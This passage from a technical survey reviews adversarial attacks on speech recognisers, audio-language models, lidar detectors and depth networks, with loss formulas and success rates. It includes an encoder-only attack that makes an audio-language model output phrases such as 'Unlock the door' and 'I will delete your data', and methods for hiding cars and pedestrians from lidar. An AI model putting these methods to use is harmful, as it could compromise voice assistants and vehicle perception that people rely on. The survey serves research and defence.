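The barrier to transfer would also disappear if large models came to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they will. They report that as vision and language models grow, the models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and they suggest that all are approaching a common statistical model of reality. Gupta and colleagues infer that if the hypothesis is right, one representation-space attack might eventually work on many models.

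Researchers disagree about the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures indicate similarity where none exists. Scores such as CKA rise when the vectors are long compared with the number of inputs, and taking the best match among many layers inflates them further. The group corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained.

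The high CKA scores that Gupta and colleagues found between independent language models may be inflated. They used 100 text samples and vectors with 2,048 to 5,120 components, conditions under which Gröger and colleagues expect inflated values. Architecture alone can also produce high scores. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training.

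*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. The measure of agreement is the overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its ten nearest according to a language model. With the 1,024 pairs of images and captions used in the original study, the two lists shared 13.5% of their entries on average. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million pairs, where much closer neighbours were available, the overlap fell to 0.8%, while two models of the same modality still agreed on roughly 35% to 62%. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

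For sound, the group found that stronger language models matched an audio encoder no better than weaker ones, though the short captions in its audio data may have hidden a trend. It also cites work that found weaker alignment for encoders of 3D data. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that no linear transformation could align image and text representations even within a single vision-language model, and suggests that scale is unlikely to change this.

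Even complete convergence in the sense of Huh and colleagues would not be enough for these attacks to carry over. Their hypothesis concerns distances between inputs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Two models could agree on every distance while the rotation $Q$ between them remained arbitrary, and an attack copied from one to the other would still lose almost all of its effect.

But an attacker who knew $Q$ could correct for it. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that independently trained image-text encoders differ largely by a single rotation or reflection, the same one for images and for text. The toy model is therefore more realistic for such encoders than the caution in the paper that introduced it suggests. An attacker who can read the vectors both encoders produce for the same inputs can estimate $Q$ and apply $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second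 model, where it has the same effect as $\delta$ had on the first.

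## Attacks on audio files and the models that hear them

In most attacks on speech recognisers, the attacker has the model's weights and gives it the altered sound as a file. This is the easiest setting for an attacker, so it is a sensible place to test whether methods from vision work on sound at all.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

Before 2018, targeted attacks on speech looked much harder than targeted attacks on images. The best earlier method, Houdini, could only reach phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that makes a recogniser output exactly the sentence $t$. Gradient descent cannot handle that condition directly, because the transcript either matches or doesn't, so they replaced it with a penalty:

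$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the target sentence, $c$ sets the weight of that term, and $\tau$ caps the perturbation's peak loudness relative to the recording. They lowered $\tau$ after each successful attack until they could find no further solution.

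The difficulty lies in $\ell$. An image classifier reports one probability per label, so the attacker can read off how likely the target is. The recogniser in this experiment, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, reports probabilities for every letter, the space and a blank symbol 50 times per second, and nothing fixes which frame belongs to which letter. To produce text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the frames "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" become "abb". A great many frame sequences, called alignments, yield the same sentence. Its probability is the sum over all of them:

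$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \; \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$$

where $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments that reduce to $t$, and $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network gives to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. Developers train such recognisers on the negative logarithm of this sum, the CTC loss (for connectionist temporal classification). Carlini and Wagner simply used the same loss for the attack.

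The mean distortion was −31 dB, but the 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is almost a fifth as high as the recording's. Each extra character in the target increased the distortion by about 0.1 dB. Generating one adversarial example took roughly an hour on a single graphics card.

The CTC loss is somewhat wasteful, because it keeps strengthening letters that already match the target. In a second version, Carlini and Wagner kept the alignment that the first attack had found and stopped optimizing a frame once its target symbol was the most likely one. This lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, but they could guarantee success only against a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With a beam search, which compares many alignments, the transcript was often close to the target but didn't match it.

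With a perturbation at −18 dB, the attack could make the network output 50 characters per second, its maximum. At −20 dB, it made the network transcribe clips of classical music as sentences. Making the network transcribe speech as silence was easiest and took only a perturbation below −45 dB. This may explain why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can erase unwanted sounds instead of creating new ones.

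The one-step gradient sign method, by contrast, could not force a chosen sentence. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off far from the target. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linearity argument fails for audio. That reading seems too strong, because the same single step did cause untargeted errors in their tests, and the well-known results with this method on images were also untargeted. Producing a chosen sentence is a far narrower goal than producing any wrong label, so part of the difference comes from the goal rather than the audio.

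Four questions remained open: whether adversarial sounds survive playback through a loudspeaker, whether one perturbation can work on any recording, whether it also fools other recognisers, and which defences from vision help. Researchers can look for universal perturbations and try out defences using only audio files and a single model, but they can't answer the questions about playback and other recognisers that way.

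### Gradients through the spectrogram

Earlier attackers had often worked on the frequency description of a sound and then had to reconstruct a waveform from it. The result usually sounded like noise. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, instead treated the conversion to frequencies as extra layers of the neural network. If $\chi$ stands for the frequency features and $F$ for the network, the gradient for the waveform $x$ is

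$$\nabla x = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F(\chi)} \cdot \frac{\partial F(\chi)}{\partial \chi} \cdot \frac{\partial \chi}{\partial x}$$

The last factor is the only addition to the usual image attack, and each of its parts has a simple derivative:

- The recogniser cuts the sound into overlapping frames and multiplies each by a fixed window. The derivative is the window itself.
- The Fourier transform, which splits a frame into frequencies, is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and these weights are its derivative.
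- The squared magnitude of a frequency component $X$ is $\text{Re}(X)^2 + \text{Im}(X)^2$, with derivatives $2\,\text{Re}(X)$ and $2\,\text{Im}(X)$.
- The logarithm of the squared magnitude has the derivative $1/|X|^2$.

The optimisation changes the waveform, so it always produces a spectrogram that some sound could have. But the logarithm makes the problem less linear. Its derivative is very large where the recording has little energy, so the slope changes abruptly in quiet passages, which may be one reason a single large step fails.

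Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser in which a network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a search then finds the most likely words. The same target sentence can be timed in many ways, so they used Kaldi's alignment tool to pick the timing that best suited the recording before optimising the attack. In one setting, this cut the word error rate, measured against the target sentence, from 64.29% to 36.43%.

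The alignment problem comes from the design of some recognisers, not from audio itself. Google's Lingvo and OpenAI's Whisper produce the transcript one piece at a time, selecting each piece from a list, so an attacker can use the standard classification loss at every step.

### A budget based on hearing

A limit on how much each value of the waveform can change, the audio equivalent of a pixel bound, is a poor measure of what a listener notices. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that the ear responds to energy, not the size of single values. A perturbation that is small by this measure can therefore be clearly audible, and a large one can be inaudible.

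The large perturbations are inaudible because of masking, in which a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies impossible to hear. MP3 encoders use this effect to compress audio. They calculate a hearing threshold for each moment and frequency band, and discard whatever lies below it. An attacker can use the same thresholds to find where a perturbation would be inaudible.

Schönherr and colleagues shrank the gradient wherever the perturbation approached the threshold. Because strict thresholds left little room, they added a tolerance $\lambda$, in decibels, by which the perturbation could exceed them. For speech recordings and 500 optimisation steps, they obtained:

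| Tolerance above the hearing threshold | Word errors relative to the target | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Word errors are the wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the reference text, so they can exceed 100%. The reference here is the attacker's sentence, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from the high-tolerance end of this table, where 98 of 100 attempts on speech produced the exact target with a tolerance of 40 dB and up to 5,000 steps. In the worst setting, music with no tolerance, 91 attempts still succeeded, although the researchers had excluded targets that were too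 long for the recording. Even with no tolerance, some of the perturbation stayed above the threshold, because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring ones.

In a listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings with nearly the same word error rates, 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. But some of the added noise was still audible, and another panel, comparing sound quality directly, usually rated the altered versions below the originals. Versions made using hearing thresholds scored higher than those made without them.

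Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to inaudibility by making the threshold part of the objective:

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{net}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big\}$$

The first term rewards the target sentence $y$. The second compares the perturbation's power $\bar p_\delta(k)$ with the hearing threshold $\theta_x(k)$ of the original at each of $K$ frequencies and penalises only the power above that threshold. Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so they first found a small perturbation under an ordinary cap, then removed the cap and pushed the parts that were still audible below the threshold. They raised $\alpha$ every 20 steps if the attack still worked and lowered it every 50 steps if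 the attack had failed.

The attack made Lingvo transcribe all 1,000 test recordings as the exact target sentences, which were about as long as the originals. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then asked 77 people to listen through headphones. The listeners reported noise in 19% of the clean recordings and 23% of the masked attacks, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method. When they heard the clean and masked versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A listener who can compare the two versions therefore has a slight chance of noticing the attack, but a victim would rarely have the original.

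Instead of adding noise, a more recent attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features that a speech network has learned and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio. A small listening study suggests that the result resembles clean speech. Caps on sample values and signal-to-noise ratios are of little use for measuring such an attack, since a regenerated waveform can differ from the original everywhere and still sound the same.

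### One perturbation for many recordings

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, which takes minutes or hours. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single one that works on any recording. They adapted the image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The condition for success had to change, because a transcript with one wrong letter already counts as a different output. They required

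$$P\big(\text{CER}(C(x),\, C(x+v)) > 0.5\big) \ge \delta \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|v\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $C$ is the recogniser, $v$ the perturbation and $\delta$ the desired success rate. CER, the character error rate, is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the first. The image algorithm also moves each input across the nearest decision boundary. A recogniser has such boundaries in every frame, so the group raised the CTC loss in small gradient steps instead.

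They computed a perturbation of about nine seconds from 5,000 recordings and tested it against DeepSpeech on other recordings. It succeeded on 89.06% of them at a mean loudness of −32 dB, and on 56.13% at −42 dB. Random noise of equal size had far less effect. The stronger version could change each 16-bit audio sample by at most 300 steps, about 0.9% of full scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed 3.9% on images.

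These perturbations only ruin the transcript. Carlini and Wagner had asked for a sound that would cause any recording to be transcribed as a chosen phrase. According to *DUAP* (2026), Zong and colleagues later built such targeted universal perturbations.

There is only weak evidence that newer recognisers resist attacks better. Xie and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. The perturbation had a hundredth of the speech's energy and covered only three seconds of each recording. It raised the word error rate from about 2% to between 10% and 19%. Projected gradient descent, tailored to each recording over the same three seconds, did no better, at 12% to 17%. An attacker who tailors the perturbation could always use the universal one, so a lower error rate suggests that the optimisation stopped short of the best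 attack.

The same group's main attack is meant for live speech, where the attacker can't know the coming words. A recogniser transcribes the first second, a language model predicts how the sentence continues, and another network generates a perturbation for the next three seconds from the sound and the text. The word error rate was 35.6% with the text and 15.2% without it. Oddly, it was only 23.5% when the recogniser's transcript of the next three seconds replaced the prediction. The text evidently helps, but perhaps not because it predicts the coming words correctly. The group ran all of these tests offline on recordings.

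### Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on roughly 680,000 hours of speech, and it copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial attacks. They used projected gradient descent to perturb 75 recordings, with perturbations 40 dB below the speech, or one ten-thousandth of its energy. For comparison, they added white noise as strong as the speech and attacked a conventional recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit.

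| Model | Parameters | Word errors, clean | With white noise at 0 dB | Under attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The attack did about as much damage to the largest Whisper model as noise with 10,000 times the energy. Whisper small handled white noise far better than the SpeechBrain model, but the two performed nearly equally under attack. Whisper's training data thus protected it against random noise but not against deliberately chosen changes to the audio. Larger models did better in both tests, though getting a third of the words wrong still makes a transcript useless for most purposes.

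Making the models transcribe a chosen sentence was harder. The first word piece of the transcript was the most difficult to force, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. The attack then succeeded on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, with somewhat lower rates for the multilingual versions. With only 17 recordings, each one counts for almost six percentage points, so most differences between model sizes mean little. The paper also requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 dB for a success but reports averages as low as 26.6 dB.

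Multilingual versions of Whisper are also vulnerable at the step before transcription, where an ordinary classifier assigns the recording a single language label. Thirty gradient steps at 45 dB were enough to make it output the wrong language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data, the word error rate then exceeded 100%. A single universal perturbation, computed from 70 sentences, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points across the languages tested.

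Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, exploited the way Whisper stops writing. The model ends a transcript by producing a special end marker, which corresponds to no real sound. The group looked for a short sound $a$ that triggers the marker at once when it comes before any recording $x^{(j)}$:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le 0.02} \; \prod_j P\big(\text{first output} = \text{end marker} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

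where $\oplus$ joins the two sounds. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds and resembles static. It works much like the adversarial patch in vision, except that an attacker can lengthen a recording, whereas a patch has to cover part of the picture. The group computed one segment for each of eight Whisper models. It left the transcript empty for between 97.8% and 99.7% of unseen recordings, while a random segment had no effect. The failures were mostly long recordings, and their transcripts still shrank considerably. For the smallest multilingual model, these averaged 74.6 words without the attack and 11 with it. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, has since studied attacks that suppress only part of a transcript.

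### Audio-language models

An audio-language model connects an audio encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions. Developers often reuse a public encoder such as Whisper's while keeping the language model secret. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked whether an attacker can succeed with access to the encoder alone.

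They first generated a spoken version of the target phrase with a speech synthesiser and ran it through the encoder, which yields a sequence of vectors $H_1, \dots, H_L$, one per frame. Then they optimised a single perturbation $\delta$ so that any recording $x$ would produce nearly the same sequence:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.02} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{\langle h_i(x+\delta),\, H_i\rangle}{\|h_i(x+\delta)\|\,\|H_i\|}\right)\right]$$

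Here $h_i(x+\delta)$ is the encoder's vector for frame $i$ of the altered recording. The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the loss is zero when every vector points in the same direction as its counterpart. The optimisation does not use the language model. In a benchmark of 1,000 steps, this attack needed half the memory of one through the full model and ran 3.7 times faster.

The group tested the attack on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, which uses the encoder of Whisper-large-v3. They computed one perturbation per target phrase on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and added it to 1,000 unseen recordings from each of three other sets: more difficult audiobook recordings, telephone-style speech in three English accents, and one-second spoken keywords. The average success rate across these sets was 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", 92.6% for "Unlock the door" and 91.5% for "I will delete your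 data". Random noise of the same size never produced a target phrase.

The wake phrase did worst on the one-second keywords, at 61.0%. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the short recordings leave too little time and that the phrase is sensitive to the sounds they contain. Length alone can't explain the result, because "I will delete your data" reached 93.6% on the same recordings.

The group counted an attack as successful if the model's output matched the target phrase after punctuation and capitals were removed, and they accepted variant spellings of the wake phrase. The model wrote "unlock the door", but the test doesn't show that an assistant built on it would unlock anything. The group also didn't try the attack on a second model with the same encoder, where success would be most worrying. A shared encoder should let the attack avoid the projector mismatch that Gupta and colleagues found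 in vision-language models. But if a developer has retrained the shared encoder, the attacker's public copy will no longer give the right gradients.

Models that process both audio and video are also vulnerable to audio attacks. In *SoundBreak* (2026), altering only the sound cut one model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

### Leaving the file

These experiments show that attack methods from vision transfer to speech. Gradient descent, universal perturbations and patch-like segments all work on sound once the attacker adapts the loss function and perturbation budget, and they still work on the large models that replaced DeepSpeech. However, a sound that succeeds as a file may not work anywhere else.

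Many of these perturbations are fragile even when the audio is never played aloud. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise, too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech, was enough to remove the target sentence. They could make the attack survive such noise by optimising over it, as Athalye and colleagues had done for images, but the perturbation became about 10 dB louder. A perturbation that survived MP3 compression was about 15 dB louder. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their own adversarial files as MP3s, the hidden command was distorted in the transcription, but the original sentence did not return either.

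Echoes make attacks harder still. The masked attacks of Qin and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time on files but 0% of the time once software simulated a room's acoustics. A version optimised over many simulated rooms succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of the samples. *Imperio* (2019) has since reported attacks that worked against Kaldi when played aloud. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports the same for wav2vec, though the noise remained audible.

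White-box success is an equally poor predictor of whether an attack will work on models the attacker has never seen. The live-speech attack that Xie and colleagues built for wav2vec 2.0 left Whisper's error rate almost unchanged.

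## Attacks on point clouds and depth networks in software

A camera-based depth network reads ordinary pixels, so an attacker can run an image attack on it after replacing the loss. An attacker can also optimise the input to a lidar detector, but first has to decide which changes to allow, how to limit them and how to obtain a useful gradient.

### Moving, adding and deleting points

If the unit vector $u$ is the direction of a lidar beam and $r$ the measured range, the reported point is $p = r\,u$. An attacker has three moves:

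- shift a point along its beam, from $r\,u$ to $(r+\Delta)\,u$
- add a point on a beam that returned no echo
- delete a point, so that its beam seems to have hit nothing

If the lidar reports only one echo per beam, a fake point on an occupied beam replaces the real one, which amounts to shifting it. Attackers can also make these kinds of changes physically. For example, in *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to remove real objects from a scan and create phantom ones.

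A pixel-style budget on the coordinates allows sideways shifts that no delayed echo could cause, and it does not limit how many points the attacker may add or delete.

One alternative is to measure the distance between whole point clouds. A simple version of the Chamfer distance, a common measure for 3D shapes, takes each point of the altered cloud $S'$, finds the nearest point of the original $S$ and averages the squared gaps:

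$$d(S', S) = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{p' \in S'} \min_{p \in S} \|p' - p\|^2$$

Shifting or adding points usually raises this distance, but deleting points doesn't, because every remaining point still coincides with an original one. An attacker could erase a whole car and the distance would still be zero. Adding the same average in the other direction, from $S$ to $S'$, only partly solves the problem, because a car with 500 points in a scan of 100,000 barely affects an average over the whole scan.

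For lidar, it is more informative to measure how much the attacker changes, such as the number of points or the angle they cover as seen from the sensor. Spoofing equipment is also limited in quantities like these.

### Why cells block gradients

Gradient attacks need the model's output to respond smoothly to the input. Many lidar detectors interrupt that response in their first step by sorting the points into cells. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, did this in the version that Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. It divided the surroundings into 512 by 512 cells, seen from above. A point at horizontal position $x$ falls into cell number

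$$i = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{s} \right\rfloor$$

where $s$ is the width of a cell and the brackets mean rounding down. The derivative of $i$ is zero inside a cell and doesn't exist at its border.

Apollo's network received eight numbers per cell. Five described the points in the cell: their maximum height, their mean height, the brightness of the highest point's echo, the mean brightness, and the number of points. Another showed whether the cell was empty, and the last two gave the direction and distance of the cell's centre. Moving a point only horizontally within its cell changes none of these numbers.

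If the grid extends 60 metres in each direction, a cell is about 23 centimetres wide. A point can move almost that far and stay in the same cell, but crossing a border changes the contents of two cells at once. Moving a point along its beam also changes its height, so some gradient remains. But on a beam that points 2 degrees downwards, 20 centimetres of extra range lower the point by only 7 millimetres. The gradient reflects this small effect but not the much larger effect of crossing a border. Adding or deleting a point changes the count by a whole number, so it has no gradient either.

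Some networks take the points directly and avoid cells. They compute $K$ features $h_k$ for every point $p_j$ and keep only the largest value of each:

$$g_k = \max_j \; h_k(p_j)$$

Barring ties, at most $K$ points determine the result. These are the critical points, and the gradient for all the others is zero. An attacker who finds the critical points knows which ones to move or delete.

Early research on point clouds used this property. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) cites 2019 work by Yang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, part of a line of research that located critical points through the maximum operation or through gradients and then disturbed or deleted them. Tan and Kotthaus later fooled classifiers by changing very few points. Their targets were computer-designed objects, each alone in its point cloud. A detector on the road also has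 to find objects among other cars and background clutter, where they are often partly hidden and distant ones have few points.

### Adding an obstacle that is not there

Cao and colleagues describe their work as the first security study of lidar perception in self-driving vehicles. The attacker has full access to Apollo's model and wants to make it report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead on an empty road.

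The group first tried spoofing without optimisation. They injected patterns such as a fake wall, in several shapes and at several angles, but none produced an obstacle. They suspected that the spoofer covered too narrow a horizontal angle, only 8 degrees. At 5 metres, 8 degrees spans 70 centimetres, whereas a car 1.8 metres wide would fill about 20 degrees.

They then turned to optimisation, starting from the usual form of a targeted attack on images:

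$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_p \qquad \text{such that} \qquad M(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in X$$

where $M$ is the model, $y'$ the output the attacker wants and $X$ the set of valid inputs. With images, the minimisation is what keeps the attack inconspicuous, and $X$ only has to exclude impossible pixel values. With lidar, $X$ matters much more. The group measured how many points the spoofer could inject and where it could place them, and modelled the possible changes as geometric transformations of the fake points as a whole. The limit on the attack thus came from hardware, not from human perception.

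Defining the target output was harder than for an image classifier, because Apollo's network outputs several values for each cell rather than a list of obstacles. These values include the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence score. Other code then ignores cells whose probability is 0.5 or less, joins the rest into clusters and keeps only clusters with an average confidence above 0.1. The group built the main rules of this code into the attack's objective.

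Optimisation alone succeeded in only 30% of cases on average, because it got stuck in local optima. The group raised the success rate to about 75% by combining optimisation with sampling across the whole range of possible transformations. Mądry and colleagues had found no such difficulty on images. The abrupt changes at cell borders and the small number of ways the attacker could move the fake points may each explain some of the difference.

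These results depend on the spoofing hardware of 2019. According to You and colleagues, newer spoofers can disturb every point in a section of the scan. Researchers have also used them to hide real objects, which is more likely to cause a fatal collision than creating a phantom obstacle.

### Hiding cars and pedestrians

You et al. asked whether an attacker has to disturb a whole object to hide it. They divided the space in front of the lidar into frustums, which were wedges one degree wide that started at the sensor. In each wedge they chose, they either deleted all the object's points or shifted them along their beams.

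They chose the wedges using integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. The method starts with all of an object's points at one base point $b_0$ and moves them to their true positions in $M = 25$ steps. At step $N$, point $j$ is at

$$p_j' = b_0 + \frac{N}{M}\, z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the vector from the base point to the true position. At each step, the group put the moved points back into the scan, ran the detector and recorded the gradient of the prediction that best overlapped with the object. Summed over all steps, the gradients give each point's contribution. A single gradient describes only what happens close to the point's present position, which is of little use when the detector responds in jumps. The sum covers a whole path.

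The group then aligned all objects of one class, entered the contributions in a grid of 64 by 32 cells and added up the grids from many scans to get one map per class. Like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the map works on objects that the attacker has not analysed, but it shows locations to attack rather than a perturbation to add. For cars, the most important cells lie along the edges. The centre contributes less, and some cells there count against a detection.

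The tests used two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, and two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. For comparison, the group recreated two earlier attacks in software, both of which disturb the central part of an object. The success rate is the share of targeted objects that the detector no longer reported.

| Targets | Wedges changed | Guided by the map | Earlier attack, shifting points | Earlier attack, deleting points |
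|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at 5 to 8 m, nuScenes | 20 | 96.55% | 78.29% | 73.47% |
| Pedestrians within 20 m, KITTI | 3 | 97.00% | 74.25% | 73.61% |

With the map, 10 wedges on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI were enough to match what the earlier attacks achieved with 20. Once the attacker had chosen the right wedges, deleting the points worked about as well as shifting them.

The group concludes that detectors rely on a small part of each object. The comparison partly supports this, since the same number of wedges did more damage at the edges than at the centre. But the attack still needed large changes. To hide every nearby car from PointPillars on KITTI, it had to disturb 30 of the 50 wedges around the car (60%) when they were chosen with the map, and all 50 when they were chosen at random.

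For other targets, the budget covered nearly the whole object. Three wedges are about 52 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres, roughly the width of a person. The group also hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 metres with five wedges, which together are 2.2 metres wide at that distance, wider than the rear of a car. A detector that misses an object after most of the object's points are removed is more like an image classifier that misses a mostly covered object than one that changes its answer because of an invisible change.

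The paper describes the attack as black-box because the attacker has no access to the target's architecture or weights. But computing integrated gradients requires some model's weights, so an attacker without access to the target's has to compute the map on a surrogate. With 30 wedges, a map made on PointPillars hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88.12%, so a detector's own map does not always give the strongest attack on it. Maps also worked across datasets. With 20 wedges, the KITTI map hid 96.64% of cars on nuScenes, slightly more than the map made from nuScenes.

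### How closely the edits match a real lidar

You et al. edited recorded scans and did not test the attack on a physical sensor. They said they aimed to study detectors, not to reproduce a particular spoofer. They still kept the edits within some physical limits. Shifted points stay on their beams, and the wedges are as wide as the average resolution of the lidars in an earlier spoofing study.

According to published measurements of spoofing errors, a fake point lands about 10 centimetres from its intended position within one scan and about 35 centimetres off between scans. For a car 5 to 8 metres away, these errors correspond to at most 1.1 and 4 degrees. When the group shifted its chosen wedges by these amounts, the success rate stayed above 98% for the smaller error and above 94% for the larger.

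Speed makes a bigger difference, because a spoofer can't reliably remove as many points from a fast vehicle's scan. Using removal rates that other researchers measured at 50 km/h, the group hid 92.70% of pedestrians with the map and 67.38% without it.

Other parts of the simulation favour the attacker. The attack takes each target's position from the dataset's labels, though the success rate stayed above 94% with a 20-degree error in a car's heading. The group also assumes that the attacker can keep disturbing the right wedges while the vehicle moves. The tests count misses in individual scans, so they don't show whether a vehicle that tracks objects over time would lose a car it had already detected.

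### A distance in place of a label

With camera-based depth networks, most of these complications disappear. The input is a photograph, the perturbation budget has its usual meaning, and the gradient reaches every pixel. If $D(x)_i$ is the depth that the network estimates at pixel $i$ and $d_i$ the true depth, the attacker can replace the classification loss with the average error over all $n$ pixels:

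$$L(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| D(x)_i - d_i \right|$$

The rest of projected gradient descent stays the same. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses this loss on 648 indoor photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. An attacker who wants a particular false depth $d^*$ can instead minimise the gap between $D(x)_i$ and $d^*$.

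An attack can make a depth estimate gradually worse, whereas a classifier's label stays correct until the attack crosses a decision boundary. Attacks on depth estimates therefore have no natural definition of success, and researchers either report the average error or choose a threshold, as Wong and colleagues did for disparities.

A stereo network receives a left image $x_L$ and a right image $x_R$, and an attack in software can change them independently:

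$$\max_{\delta_L,\, \delta_R} \; L(x_L + \delta_L,\; x_R + \delta_R) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad \|\delta_L\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; \|\delta_R\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Being able to alter the two images separately makes it easier to disrupt the matching between them, which helps explain why the gradient sign method did so much damage in the tests by Wong and colleagues. An attacker outside the computer can't do this, because both cameras photograph the same sticker on a wall, and its position in the two images agrees with its true distance. A high error rate on altered image pairs is therefore weak evidence about what a printed pattern could do.

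Adversarial patches need a similar change to the objective. With $A(p,x,l,t)$ again the image $x$ after pasting in the patch $p$ at position $l$ with transformation $t$, an attacker can look for

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\left[\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \left| D(A(p,x,l,t))_i - d^* \right|\right]$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels that should receive the false depth. This region can be larger than the patch, because a single-image network infers depth partly from the surroundings, and a patch changes those surroundings for the pixels next to it.

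Patch attacks on single-image depth estimation date back to at least 2020, when Yamanaka and colleagues published one. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites later versions, including one from 2024 that involves road markings. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used projected light instead of a sticker. Their attack made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene.

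Depth networks and classifiers both take images as input, so an attacker can also reuse a perturbation made for one task on another, as in the stereo experiment in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*. A lidar detector can't take a perturbation made for a photograph, so researchers can only reuse the procedure to compute a new attack on points.

### One image perturbation, several tasks

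Many depth networks now start from a vision foundation model, an image encoder trained on a large and varied collection of pictures and reused for different tasks. DINOv2 is a widely used example. A small additional network, the head, converts the encoder's features into depths, labels or other outputs. If an attack distorts the features, every head that depends on them receives distorted input.

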